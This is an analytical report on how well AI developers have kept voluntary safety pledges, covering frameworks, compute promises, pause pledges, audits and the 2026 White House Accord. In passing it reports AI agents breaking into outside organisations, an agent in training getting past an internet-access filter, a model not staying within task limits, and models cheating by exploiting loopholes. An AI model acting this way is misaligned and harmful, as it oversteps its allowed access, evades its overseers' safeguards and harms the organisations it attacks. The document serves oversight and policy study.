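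The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, read the documents and applied a higher standard. It found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a breakdown from the group's tracker, in which six companies met the commitments fully, four met them partly and six fell short.

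The pledge can't have caused all of these documents, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google published one a few days before the summit. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, around the deadline. The public deadline probably got those frameworks written sooner, even if it showed little about the companies' intentions. xAI's framework was a draft, which the company promised to replace within three months but took about six to replace.

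The remaining companies made little progress after the deadline. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks for the twenty companies in December 2025. Nvidia's was the only one added since METR's earlier list.

In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger action on the dangers of advanced AI. In the index, an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

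| Developer | Signed at Seoul | Framework by the deadline | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Not promised | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Draft only | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | Not promised | F (0.47) |
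| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

The four signatories that published a finished framework by the deadline later received an average grade of 2.07. The other three averaged 0.62, slightly below the 0.67 of the two developers that had not signed. In this small group, delivering on time predicted a company's later grade fairly well, but signing hardly predicted it at all.

Part of that pattern comes from how the index works. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of its 37 indicators, and safety frameworks are one of its six categories, so a developer without a framework loses marks directly. Meta got a D- in the category for current harms, which includes model tests and the handling of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- in that category, although neither had published a framework. The two developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments had signed similar Chinese commitments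 in December 2024, so they are a poor example of companies without a pledge.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several members of the panel are known for their concern about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them can add their own safety controls.

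The Seoul signatories' models also performed very differently in independent tests. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheat on a task by exploiting a loophole, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Among models from three signatories, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The order was different in another test, in which attackers hid instructions in the material a model was reading, and two other Google models resisted best. A buyer would learn more from the test that matched how it planned to use the model than from the list of signatories.

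The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had issued fuller versions of their published frameworks since 2025, as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The companies may therefore have made those additions more because of the law than because of the pledge. Some basic weaknesses remained. OpenAI's leaders could still overrule its safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

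### The election accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, promised to fight deceptive AI content in elections. Their accord had eight commitments, such as detecting faked recordings of candidates, teaching the public about them and being open about the companies' policies.

A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed what the companies had reported. The companies did not have to report and had no standard form for doing so, but they had three opportunities. About 85% replied to a letter that Senator Mark Warner sent in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and only 12 replied when the Brennan Center wrote to them in December. On average, the reports covered about two-thirds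 of the commitments.

The senator may have got more answers than the research institute because he could embarrass a company in public or call its executives to a hearing. He also wrote before the American election, when the subject was in the news, while the institute wrote after it. Either way, the companies had promised openness to everyone but were much less open when they were under less pressure.

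These figures measure what companies reported, as Wang and colleagues' scores do. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the reviewers accepted each company's claims without checking them. Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, some of which may have done what they promised. The reviewers rated Google's promise to educate the public as partly met based on its website update, which mentioned only general support for media literacy, but as fully met based on its letter to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million contribution to media literacy.

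The election results don't show whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center knew of no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. This could be because the companies' measures helped, because few people tried to use such material, or because voters ignored it.

The accord was also temporary and has expired. A company can fully keep a pledge like this and still have no obligation when the same danger returns two years later. In June 2026 an open letter published by Verified Voting (2026) asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections. Just Security criticised the accord for lacking concrete benchmarks.

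### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Writing a report or a framework takes few resources away from a company's products, but in July 2023 OpenAI pledged computing power that its products also needed. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to four years of research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. A new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead the research.

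Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. The same month, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with it. The magazine also reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

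OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do on safety and said it would do it. The company could also have argued that it still had three years left to keep the promise, since it had never named an amount for each year.

But the promise should have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023. Its pledge then came to 20 units for the research over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. Once its total had grown to 400 units, those 5 would have been just over 1% of it. If managers were refusing requests well below that level, they gave the research a low priority.

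The evidence comes mostly from people who had left OpenAI or were unhappy there, and the company does not appear to have published figures that would settle the matter. The wording was also ambiguous, because computing power used for other teams' safety research might count towards the 20%. For such a promise to be informative, a funder would need to specify the number of computing hours per quarter, define which work counts and receive the usage records.

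The announcement also gave researchers who cared about safety a reason to join OpenAI and the public a reason to trust it. OpenAI received those benefits in 2023, while most of the cost would come in later years, so even a company that did not expect to keep the promise would have had good reason to make it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a potentially more expensive promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause training more capable models if it did not yet have the safeguards they required.

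Anthropic's safety policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse for biological and other weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This kept its promise, but earlier that month Anthropic had made part of the promise easier to keep by narrowing the matching security standard, which no longer had to withstand some sophisticated insiders.

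METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. Frequent revision isn't a bad sign in itself, since researchers are still learning how to measure risks. But the February version, 3.0, removed the policy's most important promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with industry-wide recommendations that it did not commit to following alone. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In return, it promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public plan to improve its safeguards.

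Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development. It also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. It added that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest security measures without help from governments, which had done less than Anthropic had hoped.

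Han and colleagues' model of an AI race gives the first argument some support, since in the model a developer that was always careful could lose to a reckless one. But the model leaves out harm to the public and any influence a company might have on governments and rivals by pausing.

Critics can reply that competition was foreseeable, since Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the promise. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when a rival pressed ahead, and employees, customers and officials had two and a half years to rely on it. The Future of Life Institute's panel described such changes as moving the goalposts and thought they had undermined safety frameworks generally. The institute also noted that Anthropic was weakening its commitments while its chief executive was giving sharper warnings, including of a roughly 25% chance that AI leads to catastrophe.

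The new condition also makes the policy a less useful signal of commitment. As long as a strong rival is close behind, a committed developer and a careless one can both continue under the policy. An observer could tell which kind Anthropic is only if it gained a clear lead, found a serious danger and then had to choose whether to continue.

Anthropic announced the change openly, and it had not said that any model required a pause under the old rule. Withdrawing a promise before it has to be kept is less deceptive than secretly breaking it, but in either case a ministry that had counted on a pause would not get one.

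The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option of a wider slowdown. But they wanted other well-resourced developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify, and neither offered to go first.

### The pauses of 2026

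Within weeks of that assessment, both companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. Each had just discovered that its models had attacked real organisations.

In July 2026 OpenAI found that a group of its AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

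Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some of them months earlier. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October,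 because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks.

These decisions hurt the companies, but outsiders can't say how much. A pause loses training time, which matters when rivals are close, and a cancelled release loses sales. But the August pause did not keep GPT-6 Astra off the market for long. The commentator Zvi was already discussing its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *AI #195* in November, so shelving version 6.1 may have delayed OpenAI's next major release by little more than a month.

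A company indifferent to safety might also have paused. Its agents had done something that could be a crime if a person did it, and a repeat would have brought lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new laws. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September. Pausing after such an incident is therefore much weaker evidence of commitment than pausing because a test has revealed a danger unknown outside the company.

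OpenAI's written promises may still have influenced what it did. Its safety framework requires protections during development, as well as before release, for any model at its highest level of risk. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as the framework required. But less than three weeks earlier, the company had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. That incident may have made managers more willing to apply the rule, and the framework gave them a procedure to follow once they had a reason to stop.

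The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. OpenAI held the model back after its own tests found a fault, in the same month that Anthropic launched a rival model, Claude Opus 5.5. Few events in the industry's record come closer to what a government wants a pledge to guarantee. But the decision partly served OpenAI's commercial interest, since businesses don't want an agent that ignores its limits. It would have shown more about OpenAI's commitment if the model had worked well for customers and endangered only other people.

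Earlier ratings predicted, to some extent, which developers would accept delays. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores for disclosure under the White House commitments and the two best grades in July 2026, and both later accepted delays. But both companies also had known incidents to respond to, and a developer without one had less reason to stop. To separate the effect of incidents from that of companies' records, a researcher would need to compare companies with similar incidents and different records, and there are too few such companies.

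An observer who judged the companies by their record on the most relevant promises would have wrongly expected them to continue training. OpenAI had reportedly failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised them, and both companies had weakened their pledges to pause. The incidents were a far better guide to the timing of the pauses, since every pause followed within weeks of a discovery about what the companies' own agents had done.

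Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made one costly decision with no publicly known accident to prompt it. According to the Future of Life Institute, its Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to the model instead of selling it widely, and in June it released a version with safeguards, Fable 5. The people at risk were mostly users of other companies' software, so the restriction was closer to protecting outsiders than to fixing a faulty product. Anthropic may also have gained publicity and the goodwill of the organisations it allowed to use the model. It had already dropped its promise to pause when it restricted Mythos, so that promise can't explain the decision.

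## How fulfilment of a pledge can be checked

Outsiders who judge whether AI developers have kept their pledges mostly rely on what the companies choose to publish. An auditor who can read a company's test records can find out whether it ran a promised test. An evaluator who works in its offices may also learn whether managers took any notice of the result.

The available checks range from a company's own statement to direct measurement of its systems. More direct checks usually cost more and expose more of the company's secrets, so a gatekeeper has reason to choose the least direct one that can establish whether the pledge was fulfilled.

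### The ladder of checks

Self-attestation is the cheapest check, and the company pays for it. It records what the company claims, so a court or a journalist can test the claim later, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true. The Pentagon's suppliers, for example, often misjudged their own security. A company may also decline to make a statement. After the 2024 American election, FedScoop asked the sixteen signers of the White House commitments whether they would keep them under the new president (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

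Outsiders can read a company's published documents to establish that a safety framework exists, what it promises and when the company changed it. They don't need the company's permission, so the company can't choose a sympathetic reviewer. Universities and nonprofits usually pay for this work. But outsiders can read only what the company chooses to publish. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish a report six months after making a pledge, saying what they did about each promise. This would give readers more information, though they still couldn't tell whether the report was accurate.

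An auditor with access to staff and records can compare a company's public claims with its internal evidence. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, an internal team's draft critique and written answers to questions. METR also interviewed key employees.

METR later examined part of another Anthropic report, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample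 size and the framing of its questions. This criticism is some evidence that METR was independent.

However, an auditor of this kind largely depends on the documents a company hands over and the employees it makes available. A dishonest company could leave out a bad test result, and the auditor might never know. The auditor also needs the right to publish its findings. METR had early access to GPT-4 and Claude, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that this work should not count as an audit. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect the models' release.

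In most industries the audited company pays the auditor. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for its work on AI companies' models, although the companies let it access and use the models for free. Its money comes from other funders, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months and can watch managers make decisions. They might notice that a product team had set the launch date before the safety tests began, whereas an auditor who arrived later would find only a complete set of test results. Embedded evaluators can still miss meetings they aren't invited to, and they may grow sympathetic to the people they work with. The company provides the evaluators' desks and computers, and the company, a government or donors may pay their salaries.

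Technical measurement depends least on anyone's account of what happened. A tester can run a model and record what it does, and hired attackers can try to steal its weights. Data centre logs can show how much computing time each team used. Governments pay for some of this work through bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and developers pay for much of the rest.

A measurement can usually settle only a narrow question. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Those weaknesses existed regardless of what Anthropic had believed about its security. But if the tester had found none, a more skilled attacker, or one with a year to work, might still have succeeded.

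### Matching the check to the pledge

A gatekeeper can waste money by choosing a deeper check than a pledge needs, or learn nothing by choosing a shallower one. The table gives a suitable check for each of five typical pledges.

| Pledge | Check it needs | What the check can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Outside reading of the document | Whether anyone in the company follows it |
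| Test each model before release | Audit of dated test records, or a test run by an outsider | Whether a bad result would have delayed the launch |
| Secure model weights | Audit of who has access, and attempted theft by hired attackers | Methods of attack that the testers did not try |
| Reserve computing power for safety research | Measured use by each team in each quarter | Whether the research was any good |
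| Pause at a threshold | Embedded evaluators who see test results as they arrive | What the company would do at a threshold it has not reached |

Promises of computing power should be among the easier ones to check, because companies that rent it already receive bills. The bills would show a developer's total use, and its internal records would show how much went to safety research. An auditor with both could have helped settle the dispute over OpenAI's promise of 20%.

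A government that receives a model before launch can confirm that it tested the model in time, but the public may not learn the result. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), President Trump put a group led by the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, in charge of designing the American review.

A promise to pause is the hardest to check, because a company can avoid reaching the threshold for pausing by testing its model badly. An evaluator would have to judge whether the testers seriously tried to find dangerous abilities, as well as read the score. To do that, the evaluator needs to observe the tests or be able to repeat them.

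### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

All these checks except self-attestation depend on an outsider reporting honestly. In 2009 and 2010, a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company chooses and pays that outsider.

Gujarat has some of India's most polluted rivers and industrial districts. Since 1996 its High Court had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send the results to the state regulator.

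The court had included several safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. Yet regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

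For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for 233 factories, chosen at random from the 473 that had to have such audits in two industrial regions. The other 240 continued as before.

The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which could not choose another.
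- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but nobody announced the visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

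Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old rules, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. The approximate shares of readings above the legal limit were:

| | According to auditors | According to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| New rules | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the back-checks found. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit in the smoke of 73% of factories, but the back-checks found levels in that range at only 19%. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

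Some firms audited factories under both the old and the new rules, and they reported more pollution under the new ones, so the new rules didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. These firms knew how to measure correctly but had no incentive to do so under the old rules.

Whether a requirement separates committed developers from uncommitted ones can depend on the auditor's honesty. In the earlier example, a careless developer could win a contract worth 100 by promising safety work, skip the work and face a penalty of 150 if caught. If the auditor reports 35% of violations, as under Gujarat's old rules, the expected penalty is about 53, so the developer signs. If the auditor reports 86%, as under the new rules, the expected penalty is 129 and the developer stays away.

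Factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules. A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

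The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it issued a closure warning or cut off the factory's power or water more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 50% above the limit. Honest auditing therefore seems to have changed conduct only where the regulator was likely to act on the findings.

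The experiment can't show which of the four rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose suddenly when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but in the second year no factories had the other rules without the bonuses. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-check staff might eventually have started taking bribes themselves. About 30% of factories in each group did not submit an audit in the first year, though the main findings on auditors' honesty held when the researchers adjusted for that.

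Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, but call these estimates tentative. The regulator was persuaded to change its rules. It approved modifications in 2012, according to 3ie, which supported the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that new guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random.

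### The White House Accord

The Accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 relies heavily on outside auditors. The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
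- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores any part of it. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that it also appoints no federal agency to supervise the companies, and does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that the text says companies "should" have the four layers. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

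The companies agreed on some deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each is to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to announce a process for monitoring whether their models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

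Outsiders will be able to check some parts of a pledge easily, since a company can name its auditor and say when its committee met. But a company could meet every deadline even if its auditor had little access and its committee asked no difficult questions.

The weakest part of the Accord, judging by the Gujarat experiment, is that each company hires its own auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, as auditors had under Gujarat's old rules. Nobody under the Accord has powers comparable to those of Gujarat's regulator, which could take away an auditor's certificate and shut down a factory.

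The comparison may be too harsh in one respect. Gujarat had dozens of little-known audit firms, and a factory could find one that would sell it a good report. Only a few organisations can audit a leading AI developer, and one that approved a dangerous model might lose the trust of everyone who relies on its work. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American financial history suggests concern for reputation is not enough without official oversight.

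The companies could copy much of the Gujarat reform without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an independent body choose each company's auditor from an approved list. Learning how an AI developer works takes time, so the same auditor might stay for two or three years, an option Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated audits. A different evaluator could repeat some of the tests without warning.

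Linking auditors' pay to accuracy would be harder, because careful evaluators can disagree about whether a company's safety argument is convincing, whereas inspectors who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. The bonus would have to depend on questions with a right answer, such as whether the company ran a certain test before launch or how many employees could copy a model's weights.

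Even honest auditors might not change much under the Accord as it stands. In Gujarat, the factories that cleaned up were the ones that faced severe punishment. The Accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers do not include publishing what they find. If the results were public, customers and lawmakers could respond even without an official penalty.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

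On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive promised the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

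Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives the evaluators more freedom than those reports had suggested. Six METR employees received offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* also reports. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

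Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will have less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest will study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. A reader who learns only that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic would therefore not know whether the company could have stopped them from publishing their conclusions.

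METR takes no payment from Anthropic, so their arrangement avoids one of the two conflicts of interest in Gujarat's old system. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic still chose METR, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend that company, even without being paid by it.

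METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May it published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access. Between the October announcement and 5 November it also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The record would be more reassuring if METR had already reported something that led Anthropic to cancel a launch or lose a large customer, and had kept its access afterwards.

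Anthropic compares the evaluators to the officials whom financial regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are far too few to audit a leading developer. They will receive as much information as ordinary employees and will also need time for their own tests. He still prefers the arrangement to having no evaluators.

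Close contact may also affect evaluators' judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can reduce this bias. But those auditors visited a factory for about a day at a time, while METR's staff may work beside Anthropic's for months. METR could lower the risk by rotating its staff, or by having colleagues who had never worked at Anthropic repeat some of their analysis. Repeating the analysis would require Anthropic to relax its rules, because even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects currently can't see the embedded team's work.

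Embedded evaluators also create a security risk, because a thief who could not break into Anthropic might try its evaluators instead. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold some secrets from evaluators, as well as a possible motive to hide embarrassing ones.

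OpenAI has shown less progress. In October, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported finding several new weaknesses during three weeks of attacks on the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. The test was useful, and OpenAI took some risk by allowing it, but a three-week test of one system does not fulfil a promise to let evaluators work inside the company. METR's posts up to 5 November include no report from a team embedded at OpenAI, though other evaluators may have begun work there.

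METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether a redaction could have changed the result without seeing what was removed.

### Graded audits and state laws

The word "audit" can describe anything from a week of interviews to months inside a company, so some researchers want auditors to state how deeply they looked. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". An audit at the lowest level covers particular systems for a limited time. The highest level requires continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

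With such a scale, a ministry could ask for a higher level when a model would handle more dangerous work, and a developer could no longer present a brief review as a thorough one. But the level would be only as reliable as the auditor who awarded it, and the Gujarat factories easily bought reports in the correct format. The scale would therefore work best if someone other than the developer chose the auditor or repeated part of the audit.

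Illinois's SB 315 is an audit law for AI developers, whereas California's SB 53 requires no outside audit. Undergoing a compulsory audit doesn't show that a developer is committed, but the audit could still reveal broken promises if the auditors have enough access and reason to report what they find.

California's SB 813, in the version debated in 2025, would have rewarded developers for accepting outside checks. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer whose certified model hurt someone would have had a defence in some lawsuits. This could particularly attract careless developers, who expect more lawsuits and so would gain more from the defence. If developers could choose among several certifying bodies, the bodies might also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The state would need to check their work and close down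 the bad ones.

Another California bill, AB 1405, would in its 2025 version require auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct. Registration would make it easier to find out who audits AI companies. But Gujarat also certified its auditors and could strike them off, and they still hid most violations. Complaints are unlikely to solve this problem, because the people most likely to notice a false audit work for the auditor or the developer. A state that wanted accurate reports would probably have to repeat some of the auditors' tests itself.

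### Pressure that has not yet come

Even the most thorough audit is evidence only about the past. An audit in December might confirm that a developer's safety team can delay a launch, but it can't show whether the team could still do so in June if a rival released a much better product while the developer was running short of money.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints, companies can easily persuade themselves that they must cut testing a little short to keep up with competitors. Managers who reason this way may have answered an auditor's questions sincerely months earlier, because they did not yet know how they would react to the pressure.

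An auditor can look for arrangements that would make it harder for the company to change its mind later, such as a safety officer whom the chief executive can't overrule, or a deposit the company would lose by breaking its pledge. If the company has never faced an expensive choice about safety, interviews and rehearsals are a poor substitute, because nobody loses money by cancelling a hypothetical launch.

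Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they may still be on site when the company comes under pressure to break a pledge. They can discover a broken pledge sooner, though they can't predict what managers will do. If the company plans to release a model in a week, early discovery could matter more than a detailed audit published six months later.

The pressure that leads a company to skip a test could also lead it to dismiss its evaluators. Under the White House Accord, a company would face no penalty for dismissing its auditor. A contract could require the developer to tell its customers within a day if an evaluator leaves or loses access, and allow the evaluator to explain why.
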